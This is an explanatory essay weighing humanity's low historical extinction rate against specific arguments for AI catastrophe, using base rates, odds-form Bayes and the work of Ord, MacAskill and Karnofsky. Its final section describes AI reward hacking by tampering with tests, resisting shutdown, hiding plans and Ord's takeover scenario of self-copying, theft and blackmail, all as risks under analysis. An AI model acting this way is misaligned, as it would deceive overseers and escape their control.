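# How far a low historical extinction rate should count against specific arguments for AI catastrophe

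## The survival record, the 0.1 percent figure and how evidence changes odds

Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some optimists answer that humanity has survived for about 200,000 years, which suggests a chance of extinction near 0.1 percent per century. They conclude that arguments for an AI catastrophe need extraordinary evidence. Their opponents reply either that the specific facts about AI provide that evidence, or that the survival record is the wrong starting point for estimating the risk.

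In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who doubted the danger from AI and 11 who worried about it debate the question for eight weeks. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that, by the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 20 percent. Some of that gap existed before anyone discussed AI, because the two groups were reasoning from different parts of the past. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group had in mind what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

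### Inside view and outside view

Forecasters take their vocabulary for this kind of reasoning from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the standard illustration, from *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls assembling a team in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After a year of steady progress, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox replied that about 40 percent had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. Fox's own estimate, minutes earlier, had been as optimistic as the others', and the book took another eight years.

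The team first guessed from the inside view, forecasting from the particulars of their own case, such as the number of chapters planned and the time the first two had taken. Fox's second answer gave them the outside view, a forecast that sets those particulars aside and relies on what happened in comparable cases. The cases chosen for comparison, here other teams writing a curriculum from scratch, are the reference class. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class, here a 40 percent rate of failure.

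Kahneman treats the base rate as an anchor, then adjusts it for what is known about the specific case. Fox rated the team slightly below average, so the right forecast was slightly worse than the base rate. Kahneman also concedes that the outside view's accuracy about his own book was a fluke, and he claims only that the method gives a roughly correct estimate "if the reference class is properly chosen". Much of the dispute about AI depends on that condition.

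The method is hard to apply to human extinction. Fox could think of several other teams, but humanity has never gone extinct, so there are no past cases to count. Estimates of the base rate therefore usually rely on how long humanity has already lasted.

### From 200,000 years to 0.1 percent

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) considered estimating the risk by adding up the known natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but rejected the idea because nobody can be sure the list is complete. A survival record covers every natural hazard, including undiscovered ones.

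The model assumes a constant yearly extinction rate, μ. Fossil studies suggest this is a decent approximation for many kinds of animal. The probability that a species survives beyond t years is then e^(−μt), so a high rate makes a long survival record improbable. Using t = 200,000, a conservative age for anatomically modern humans, we can work out which rates would make our survival to the present too unlikely to believe.

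The bound on the extinction rate depends on how improbable a survival record we are willing to accept, and the paper uses more than one cut-off. Suppose we reject any annual rate μ that would have given humanity less than a 10 percent chance of surviving for 200,000 years. Setting e^(−200,000μ) equal to 0.1 gives μ = ln(10)/200,000, or about 0.0000115 a year, which is 1 in 87,000. Over a century that comes to 1 − e^(−100μ), or 0.115 percent, which is rounded down to the 0.1 percent used in the debate. If we reject only rates that would have given humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, the bound is 1 in 14,000 a year, or about 0.69 percent per century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard a natural rate above that as all but excluded.

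Both bounds depend on the starting point chosen for the survival record. The next table converts their yearly rates into percentages per century for each of the four starting points.

| Record counted from | Years survived | Highest rate per century leaving a 10% chance of survival | Highest rate per century leaving a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 0.115% | 0.69% |
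| Modern human fossil, Morocco | 315,000 | 0.073% | 0.44% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 0.039% | 0.23% |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 0.012% | 0.07% |

The 0.1 percent figure is the loosest in its column, and it is an upper limit, though people often use it as an estimate. The 10 percent in the derivation is the chance of surviving this long if the extinction rate were 1 in 87,000 a year. The chance that the rate is actually that high also depends on which rates seemed plausible before looking at the record. Someone who first treated all rates as equally plausible would end up with an average estimate of 1 in 200,000 a year, or 0.05 percent per century. The estimate would be lower still for someone who initially thought very small rates more plausible.

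Toby Ord, the philosopher who co-wrote the paper, gives about the same number in 80,000 Hours' interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, where he says that 2,000 centuries of survival point to a natural risk of "something less than one in 2000" per century. *Summary of The Precipice*, a digest of Ord's book on existential risk, likewise gives a best guess below 0.05 percent and a near-certain upper limit of 0.34 percent. The 0.1 percent figure is therefore probably too high for natural extinction, by a factor of two or more.

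### Could the record be a product of luck?

The survival record may be a biased guide to extinction risk, because nobody can look back on a history in which their own species died out. Even if high extinction rates had wiped out nearly every human-like species in the universe, the few survivors would still find a reassuring record.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test the worry by adding a second event to the model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its own past, and counting only the histories in which that moment comes before extinction. In the simplest version, the event has the same chance of happening each year. However slowly such observers tend to emerge, the correction is small, raising the 10 percent bound from 0.0000115 a year to at most about 0.000019, or 0.19 percent per century.

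Suppose the extinction rate were 1 in 1,000 a year and scientific observers normally took a million years to appear. Almost every species would die out before producing any. In the rare exceptions, observers would have appeared extremely early, typically after about 1,000 years, because few species would survive much longer than that. Those observers would look back on a short survival record. Ours is long, which is evidence against an extinction rate that high.

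The argument fails if early observers are impossible. If science required a fixed 200,000 years of preparation, every species that developed it would have a survival record at least that long, however great the danger had been, and the record would carry no information about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a requirement implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have a chance of only e^(−20), about 2 in a billion, of lasting 200,000 years. Anyone who accepts that a species could be that lucky should also accept that science might have come early. The archaeology also suggests that the timing could vary, since some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The philosopher Thomas (2024) goes further in *Dispelling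 the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that histories nobody could have observed do not bias estimates of risk at all.

Extinction rates in other species provide a check that does not depend on human luck. The highest of the mammalian rates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 0.018 percent per century, well under the upper bound for humans. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Supervolcanoes are harder to square with the bound. One estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, far more often than once in 87,000 years. If every such eruption caused human extinction, the bound would be too low. But the largest eruption of the past two million years came 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa did well before and after it.

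As a bound on natural extinction, then, the number holds up.

### What the bound does not cover

The calculation bounds only the rate of natural extinction. It assumes that people today face the same rate as their ancestors did, or a lower one, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude human-made dangers. They write in their abstract, "No similar guarantee can be made for risks that our ancestors did not face".

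A variant of their model, in which the rate changes over time, shows why. The record limits only the average rate over the whole period, and a recent change barely affects an average over 200,000 years. Suppose a new danger had appeared in 1945 and carried a 1 percent chance of extinction every year since. Spread over the full record, that appalling risk would add about 0.000004 to the yearly average, roughly a third of what the tighter bound permits.

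Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that single year would still have been more than four times their most conservative bound. They also list artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, among the future technologies whose dangers people should be slow to dismiss. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next century, about 200 times his ceiling for all natural risks combined. He sees no conflict between the two figures. He explains in the 80,000 Hours interview that the survival record is reassuring about asteroids but not about human-made risks, though it doesn't show that those risks are high.

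The optimists therefore have to treat something like 0.1 percent as the chance of extinction per century from any cause, including AI, until specific evidence shows otherwise. The 2019 paper does not supply that step. Whether the old rate bears on AI at all is a separate question. If it does, how much evidence would it take to change the estimate of someone who starts at 0.1 percent?

### Bayes' rule in odds form

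Bayes' rule answers this, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 0.1 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 999. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds, however alarming it looks.

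MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) uses the example of Marfan's syndrome, a connective tissue disease that affects about 1 person in 15,000. A certain set of eye problems occurs in 70 percent of people who have the disease and 7 percent of people who do not, so the likelihood ratio is 10. For a patient with those eye problems, the odds rise from about 1 in 15,000 to about 1 in 1,500. Although the evidence is good, the patient almost certainly does not have the disease. A second sign, unusually long fingers relative to the wrist, has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the patient has both signs, the combined ratio is 90 and the probability of disease rises to 0.6 percent.

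The two factors multiply to 90 only if the signs are independent, meaning that once we know whether the patient has the disease, seeing one sign does not make the other any more likely. If the signs shared a cause other than the disease, together they would count for less than 90. Two arguments that share a premise would likewise count for less than the product of their separate factors.

The next table applies the rule to someone who starts at 0.1 percent.

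| Probability to reach | Odds | Likelihood ratio needed from 0.1% | Further factor over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | about 10 | about 10 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 111 | 11 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 999 | 9 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | about 8,990 | 9 |

The last column shows that going from 0.1 percent to 1 percent takes slightly more evidence than going from 50 to 90 percent. This may be surprising, because the first change is less than one percentage point and the second looks like a change of worldview.

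Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, one of which ends in catastrophe. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of catastrophe amounts to keeping that future and striking out nine in ten of the others. After one round, about 100 harmless futures remain and the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent. After a second, about ten remain and the chance is 9 percent. After a third, one remains and the chances are even. A fourth round raises the chance of catastrophe to 91 percent. Each round multiplies the odds by ten, but the early rounds barely change the percentage because so many harmless futures remain.

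Percentages hide how much the odds change, so some people prefer to count evidence in bits, or doublings of the odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* contrasts a rise from one in a million to 1 percent with a rise from 10 to 11 percent. Both are about one percentage point, but the first multiplies the odds by about 10,000 and the second by about 1.1. A given piece of evidence shifts everyone's odds by the same number of bits, whatever they believed beforehand. A 0.1 percent prior is almost exactly ten bits below even odds.

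In the online discussion *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, one commenter observed that moving from 0.01 percent to 1 percent takes more evidence than moving from 10 percent to 90 percent. This is correct by a small margin, since the first move multiplies the odds by 101 and the second by 81. In the Forecasting Research Institute study, the sceptics put the probability at 0.12 percent and the worried group at 20 percent, so their odds differed by a factor of about 208. Evidence strong enough to bring the sceptics up to 20 percent would take the worried group to 98 percent, if that group had not already counted it.

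We can calculate how strong "extraordinary evidence" would have to be, though this doesn't settle the likelihood ratio for AI. Moving from 0.1 percent to 10 percent takes a ratio of 111. Two independent pieces of evidence could supply that if each were about ten or eleven times likelier in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that is not. That is demanding, but evidence in ordinary life can meet such demands. The probability that a stranger has a particular full name might start out below one in a million, yet most of us believe the name as soon as the stranger tells us.

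How strong the evidence must be also depends heavily on the starting figure. The ratio needed to reach 10 percent is nearly 1,000 if the starting figure is 0.012 percent, from the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo*, but only 16 if it is the near-certain ceiling of 0.69 percent. Other reference classes give an even wider range. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) reports priors for AI-caused extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the reference class. Someone who starts at 1 in 6 is already above 10 percent and would need evidence against catastrophe to get down to it.

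## The case that the prior should resist strongly

Many optimists accept Bayes' rule but stay close to their prior because they think the evidence about AI is weak. Grilo (2024), in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, used six centuries of war deaths to estimate the chance that a conflict wipes out humanity, and found it very close to zero. Grilo answers the objection that AI or engineered diseases will make future wars different by arguing that "extraordinary evidence would be required to move up sufficiently many orders of magnitude", and attributes high estimates of risk largely to underweighting the outside view.

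The slogan behind that answer is much older than AI. It makes a sound point about probability, but people often use it against claims it doesn't fit.

### From miracles to likelihood ratios

The familiar wording, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", is usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who never defined "extraordinary". *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, cites Sagan using it in the Washington Post in December 1977. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi claimed to have coined it by adapting remarks of David Hume and Pierre-Simon Laplace. According to Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, Sagan popularized it with a 1979 book that discussed levitation, alien visitors and razor blades that stay sharp inside pyramids.

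Hume argued in his 1748 essay on miracles that we should believe a report of a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the report to be false. Laplace later explained what makes an event "extraordinary" using an urn that holds a million balls, one black and the rest white. Suppose someone draws a ball, and a witness who misreports one draw in a thousand says it is black. Over a million draws, we should expect about one true report of a black ball and about 1,000 false ones. The chance that this ball is black is therefore about 0.1 percent, even though the witness is almost always right.

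The witness's word has a likelihood ratio of 999, and the odds against a black ball were 999,999 to 1. In effect, the maxim means that evidence makes a claim more likely than not only if its likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against the claim. For someone who starts at 0.1 percent, the ratio must exceed 999. Ordinary evidence can be enough, and Deming describes extraordinary evidence as just a very large number of ordinary observations.

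Deming mainly objects that people use the maxim against claims that are merely new. He reads Hume as reserving the word "extraordinary" for claims that a huge body of existing evidence directly contradicts. In 2007, a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid had struck North America 12,900 years ago and set off a cold period. They cited iridium, glass spherules and signs of widespread fire in the sediment, but two critics still called this an extraordinary claim and demanded extraordinary evidence. Deming also imagines someone who has always lived in the tropics and hears that water can turn solid. That person has seen water thousands of times and would think the claim contrary to nature, but has never seen water in the cold.

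How strongly the historical record counts against an AI catastrophe depends on whether such an event would contradict past experience or fall outside it. Humanity has survived some 2,000 centuries, which is a lot of observations, but none of those centuries contained machines more capable than people. Optimists therefore need some reason to think that the old observations still apply.

### Extrapolating from past wars

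Grilo offers the most data. He took Peter Brecke's catalogue of conflicts between 1400 and 2000, corrected it for missing records, and calculated what share of the world's population died in conflict each year. The average was 0.09 percent and the worst year was about 1 percent. Extinction would mean 100 percent, so he had to extrapolate far beyond the data. He used Pareto distributions, in which every tenfold increase in severity cuts the frequency by the same factor. When he fitted one to the 32 worst years, the chance of extinction was about 9 in a trillion per year, or roughly one in a billion per century.

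Someone who started from Grilo's figure would need a likelihood ratio of about 120 million to reach 10 percent, whereas someone who started at 0.1 percent would need 111. Most of Grilo's resistance therefore comes from the starting figure, which is very unstable. Fitting the same kind of curve to almost half of the years, instead of the worst 32, gives roughly 0.01 percent per year, more than ten million times higher. Grilo prefers the smaller number because very severe years become rare much faster than moderately severe ones, and extinction lies at the severe end. He also fitted 111 types of distribution, including the Pareto, to the worst tenth of the years. The median estimate was zero, but the 95th percentile was about 5 percent per year, which he rightly rejects because humanity would then have had almost no chance of surviving from 1400 to 2000.

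I doubt that six centuries of wars can support a figure as low as one in a billion. Every war in the catalogue had humans on both sides, and the winners usually wanted survivors to rule. The method would also give a tiny figure for asteroids if we applied it to the last 200 years of asteroid deaths, but astronomers have better evidence because they can count the asteroids. For nuclear war, Grilo separately estimates a risk of about 1 in 2 billion per year from the details of the weapons and their effects, some 9,000 times lower than the figure he takes Ord to have assumed. He offers no comparable calculation for AI alongside it.

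### Is this century special?

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar demand for evidence, without using data on disasters, in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He examines the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. This claim follows from the view of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, that the first AI far more intelligent than humans could determine the whole future of civilisation and may arrive within decades. MacAskill argues that if it is extremely improbable that we live at such a moment, we should also doubt their view of AI.

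His prior treats each of us as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 10 percent takes a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. For comparison, he says a clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a ratio of around 3, and a ratio of 100 counts as "decisive". When he wrote, the arguments about AI were informal, rested on little data and had received little outside criticism, so he saw no reason to give them much more weight than a good trial.

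One reply is that we believe improbable things all the time. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a chance of about 1 in 10^68, yet we still believe our eyes when someone deals it. MacAskill answers that some improbable claims are also "fishy". If the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that would explain the order much better than chance. Likewise, if our reasoning tells us that we live at the most important moment in history, a mistake in the reasoning is a more likely explanation than our actually living at that moment. Such a mistake could arise because people notice the events around them more than distant ones, and because those who want action on extinction risk have a motive to overstate it. MacAskill quotes Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to unify China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

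In an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) estimated how often people would make such mistakes. Suppose that people at the true turning point would certainly see signs of it, and that people in one ordinary century out of 100 would see equally strong signs. He thought one in 100 was conservative, given how momentous the Reformation or the world wars must have seemed at the time. The likelihood ratio is then at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. His final estimate was between 0.1 and 1 percent, which he described as "very made-up and very unstable".

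This false-alarm argument seems to me the most useful part of MacAskill's case, because it still works with a much higher prior. Someone who starts at a 0.1 percent chance of AI catastrophe can justify raising it to at most about 9 percent if equally convincing arguments turn up for one harmless technology in 100, and to about 1 percent if they turn up for one in ten.

The random-draw prior is harder to apply to extinction. MacAskill applies it to the combined claim that we are unusually influential and that an enormous number of people will follow us. If AI killed everyone this century, the second half would be false, so a low probability for the combined claim doesn't make extinction improbable. Ord made a related point in the comments on the 2019 post. The prior is low because it assumes a very long future, and that assumption is compatible with, say, a 50 percent chance of extinction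 in the next century.

Ord mainly disagreed with MacAskill's choice of prior. He agreed that the available evidence probably couldn't overcome a prior as low as MacAskill's, but thought that prior was wrong. An early extinction rules out a later one, so he would give earlier centuries more weight. He illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every rate as equally likely and gives something that has not happened in n periods a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. After 2,000 centuries, that chance is again about 0.05 percent.

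He then suggested counting human lives instead of years. By his estimate, about one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century makes up about a twentieth of human history. This makes the chance about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent if we begin with a prior that favours very high and very low rates. Raising 5 percent to 10 percent takes a likelihood ratio of only 2.1, compared with 222 when starting from 0.05 percent.

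MacAskill objected that Laplace's rule would give the first human a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever, even if that human knew that billions of others would follow. Ord replied that he would use the rule only where the total population was radically unknown or where an early occurrence ruled out later ones. I think Ord is right, since an early extinction plainly rules out a later one. MacAskill's other complaint, that the answer depends on when we start counting, is harder to dismiss. The choice between counting years and counting lives matters even more. Asteroids arrive at the same rate however many people are alive, so it makes sense to count years for them. Dangers that people create might grow with the number of people, but neither unit is obviously right for AI. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, also criticises MacAskill's arguments and finds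 his definition of influence ambiguous.

### False alarms, survivors and countermeasures

Another reason to expect the old rate to continue is that people have often overestimated the dangers of new technology. MacAskill's 2019 post lists trains, bicycles, genetically modified crops, nuclear power and many modern drugs as examples. He admits that these are only anecdotes and says he would love to see a thorough investigation.

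We can't calculate the false-alarm rate from a list of failures alone. We'd also need to know how many harmless technologies caused no alarm, and how often the alarming arguments were as good as the ones about AI. Hardly any of the fears on MacAskill's list concerned human extinction, and nobody would survive to record that a prediction of extinction had come true. The failures are a good reason to distrust alarm in general, but we can't use them to decide whether to cap the likelihood ratio at 10 or at 100.

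Another reason for doubt is that killing everyone would be very difficult. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, notes that many AI researchers consider extinction plausible, but uses simple arithmetic to argue that it would be hard to cause. If 8,000 survivors were enough to rebuild the population, a disaster would have to kill all but one in a million of the world's 8 billion people. A plague that killed 99.9 percent would be far worse than the Black Death but would still leave 8 million people alive, many of them in remote places.

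This is a strong argument against extinction by accident. It is weaker against an AI that aims to kill people, because such an AI, unlike a plague, could seek out survivors. It also has little bearing on the other kind of existential catastrophe, an unrecoverable collapse, which could leave millions alive. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, grants that extinction may seem unlikely but does not rule it out, and includes AI among the new threats people have created.

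Optimists also expect society to respond to danger, as it has before. Grilo points out that weapons improved over the 600 years his data cover, yet the share of people dying in conflict fell slightly. The trend is weak, since the year explains only about 8 percent of the variation, and Grilo isn't sure it would hold under a different correction for missing records. But it fits the idea that people get better at protecting themselves as they get better at doing harm.

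We risk counting the same evidence twice here. When people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning looks like a false alarm afterwards, so some failed predictions may be examples of society responding well. But the 0.1 percent figure already includes the benefit of past successful responses. Our habit of responding is therefore a reason to think the figure still applies, not a reason to lower it.

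### How far should a noisy argument move us?

Suppose an optimist hears an argument that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and can't find anything wrong with it. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, proposed a way to decide how far to move in cases like this. He was writing about donations, and was partly arguing against people who thought charities that reduce extinction risk must be the best ones because the stakes are so high.

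Karnofsky's simplest example is a website that ranks beers. It gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 out of 5, and then adds the real ones. The more real reviews a beer has, the closer its score is to their average, so a beer with three five-star reviews gets 3.97 and a beer with a hundred gets 4.88.

An argument about AI has no count of reviews, so we have to judge its reliability in some other way. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky. Suppose that our uncertainty about the true value follows a bell curve, and so do the errors in the argument. The best estimate is then a weighted average:

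new estimate = (prior ÷ s₀² + argument ÷ s₁²) ÷ (1 ÷ s₀² + 1 ÷ s₁²)

Here s₀ is the standard deviation of the prior, and s₁ is the standard deviation of the argument's errors. Doubling s₁ cuts the argument's weight to a quarter.

Small probabilities are easier to work with as the base-10 logarithm of the odds, where one unit is a factor of ten. A probability of 0.1 percent is about −3, and 10 percent is about −0.95. A prior centred on 0.1 percent with a spread of 0.5 on this scale expresses about two-thirds confidence that the true risk lies between 0.03 and 0.3 percent.

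If the argument for 10 percent has a spread of 1, meaning that arguments like it are typically wrong by a factor of ten in the odds, the prior gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 and the argument gets a weight of 1. The new estimate is (4 × −3 + 1 × −0.95) ÷ 5 = −2.59, or about 0.26 percent. If the argument has a spread of only 0.25, it is typically wrong by less than a factor of two and gets a weight of 16. The new estimate is then (4 × −3 + 16 × −0.95) ÷ 20 = −1.36, or about 4 percent.

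The unreliable argument multiplies the odds by 2.6 and the reliable one by 43. Accepting 10 percent at face value would multiply them by 111. This is probably the best version of the optimists' position, because they can admit that they see no flaw in an argument and still barely change their estimate, provided that arguments of that kind are usually far off. One reason to think so would be that they depend on a long chain of uncertain premises.

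More arguments help if they are independent, and GiveWell gives extra weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of reasoning support. Four independent arguments for 10 percent, each with a spread of 1, have a combined spread of 0.5 and bring the estimate to 1 percent. It would take sixteen to reach 4 percent. No number of them would take it above 10 percent, because this model treats each argument as a rough measurement of the risk. If we multiplied likelihood ratios instead, enough independent evidence could push the probability as close to 100 percent as we like.

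Karnofsky also applied the formula to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens some enormous harm if you refuse. If the prior is 0 with a spread of 1, and a claim of size X has an error that is also X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). Bigger threats then count for less, since a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. But this happens because the error grows with the claim, and there's no general reason why an argument for a 10 percent risk should be less reliable than one for a 1 percent risk.

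### How confident should the prior be?

The results so far assume a prior with a spread of 0.5, and they depend heavily on that assumption. The next table shows the estimate that someone whose prior is centred on 0.1 percent reaches after hearing an argument for 10 percent.

| Spread of the argument | Prior spread 0.5 | Prior spread 1 | Prior spread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13% | 0.26% | 1.0% |
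| 1 | 0.26% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |

The same numbers keep appearing because only the ratio between the two spreads matters. An optimist who ends up at 0.26 percent and a worried person who ends up at 4.2 percent could agree completely about how reliable the argument is.

Someone worried about AI can object that a narrow prior assumes what is in dispute. With a spread of 0.5, the chance that the true risk is 10 percent or more is about 1 in 46,000 before we consider any argument about AI. With a spread of 1, the chance is about 1 in 50. The survival record can justify a narrow prior for natural hazards but, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warned, not for dangers our ancestors never faced. An optimist who wants the narrow prior has to defend it with other evidence, such as the record of false alarms or the way people have coped with new weapons.

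Widening the prior also raises the starting probability of catastrophe. The figures in the table are medians, meaning the true risk is equally likely to be above or below them. The overall probability of catastrophe is the prior's average, which the high possibilities raise a lot. A prior with a median of 0.1 percent has an average of about 0.2 percent if its spread is 0.5, but about 1 percent if its spread is 1.

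GiveWell has no formula for choosing the spread. Karnofsky concedes that "reference classes are debatable" and notes that the beer website never justified using ten imaginary reviews instead of one or a hundred. He believes it once used more, and that the rankings changed dramatically when it cut the number. He still thinks it is a mistake to claim a very weak prior and then take rough estimates literally, since we all know something about how things usually turn out. He relies on intuition himself, though he admits this can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe.

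Ord also commented on that post, agreeing that estimates should be pulled towards the prior. He gave the example of someone who scores 150 on an IQ test and should expect a lower score on the next one. But he thought bell curves were the wrong shape for cases like Pascal's mugging. The shape matters for AI too, because a bell curve treats values far from its centre as nearly impossible.

Suppose instead that we are 95 percent confident that the old rate still applies, with the same narrow curve around 0.1 percent. We give the other 5 percent to the possibility that AI breaks with the past, in which case the risk is around 10 percent, again with a spread of 0.5. An argument for 10 percent with a spread of 1 raises the chance that AI breaks with the past from 5 to 22 percent. An argument with a spread of 0.25 raises it to 98 percent. Optimists could reasonably say that 5 percent is too high,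 but they would then have to defend a lower number. Someone who draws a single narrow curve around 0.1 percent has set this chance close to zero without giving a reason.

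## The case that specific mechanisms outweigh the prior

Someone who worries about AI can accept the 0.1 percent prior and still arrive at a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. That update requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111, and people often come across much stronger evidence. Showing that the facts about AI are that strong is harder. Those who believe they are rely on a causal account of how AI could escape human control, and on probabilities that nobody has measured.

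### Strong evidence in everyday life

In *Strong Evidence is Common*, the AI researcher Mark Xu calculates how much evidence he gives people by telling them his name. The odds that a stranger is named Mark Xu are at best one to a million. Once he has said his name, he thinks most people would happily bet at 20 to 1 that "Mark Xu" appears on his driving licence. His statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 20 million, or 24 bits. Xu accepts that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but adds that such evidence "might be more common than you think".

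The ratio is so large because a liar could choose from so many other names. Suppose one stranger in 20 gives a false name and picks it at random from a million. Then only one in 20 million people with other names would say "Mark Xu", while almost everyone with that name would.

A statement is much weaker evidence if a liar could easily have said the same thing. One reader of Xu's post pointed out that a stranger claiming to be Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, would arouse suspicion, because people who are joking prefer famous names. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of the post, gives the example of asking a stranger "Are you evil?" and hearing "no". That answer has a likelihood ratio below 2, because evil people would also say no.

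Another reader, Marcello Herreshoff, noticed that huge ratios mostly occur when evidence makes an improbable idea plausible, and seldom when it makes a plausible idea certain. If one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfect forgery, no driving licence can make us more than 99.9 percent sure who someone is. This helps the worried side, since raising the probability of catastrophe from 0.1 to 10 percent only makes it plausible.

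But learning someone's name from them is much simpler than judging an argument about a new technology. Xu had already warned in *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule* that people confused enough to be working through Bayes' rule explicitly probably don't have very strong evidence. When he does so himself, he usually puts the likelihood ratio between 1 to 100 and 100 to 1, and the 111 to 1 needed here is just outside that range.

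### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Trains and bicycles alarmed people too, but nobody could explain how they would end civilisation. There is an explanation of how AI could, and Ord gives a version of it in *The Precipice* (2020). The online post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces the chapter.

The argument starts from the fact that humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, which Ord attributes to intelligence. If researchers built machines that surpassed people in almost every domain, people would lose the advantage that put them in charge. There is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best.

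The change could also be fast. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, used to lead the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He argues in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that once AI systems can do all of AI research, each improvement gives the companies more and better researchers. He says six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. He calls the evidence for such a feedback loop very uncertain, and thinks full automation could be several months or several years away.

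More capable machines would be no threat if their goals reliably matched ours, but developers don't know how to ensure this. They train many systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a system's actions so that it gets better at whatever earns the reward. Developers can write the reward rule themselves or have the system infer it from people's behaviour. Ord argues in his chapter that nobody is close to inferring human values fully from behaviour, and that they are too complicated to write down. A programming assistant rewarded whenever its code passes a test, for example, might learn to tamper with the test.

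Even a slightly wrong goal could be dangerous, because power helps with almost any goal. A system can't pursue its goal after someone switches it off or replaces that goal, and it can usually achieve more with extra money and computers. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have reason to avoid shutdown, gather resources and hide what it was doing until people could no longer stop it.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls that his main objection in early 2025 was that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us. He now thinks such arguments have well-known answers. In this case, the answer is that an AI would only need to be good at choosing actions that achieve its goal, and wouldn't need to feel fear or hatred. Sceptics also joke that the AI is supposed to be clever enough to take over the world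 but too stupid to see that we wouldn't like it. Ord replies that the AI would see this and hide its plans for that reason. Researchers don't yet know how to build a system that changes its own goals when they conflict with ours.

Ord also describes how a takeover might begin. The AI copies itself onto thousands of poorly protected computers, takes over millions more, steals money from bank accounts to pay people, and blackmails others. Human criminals have already done all of this. To control the world, the AI would also have to do something like design new weapons or manipulate national leaders, and Ord admits that this part is more speculative.

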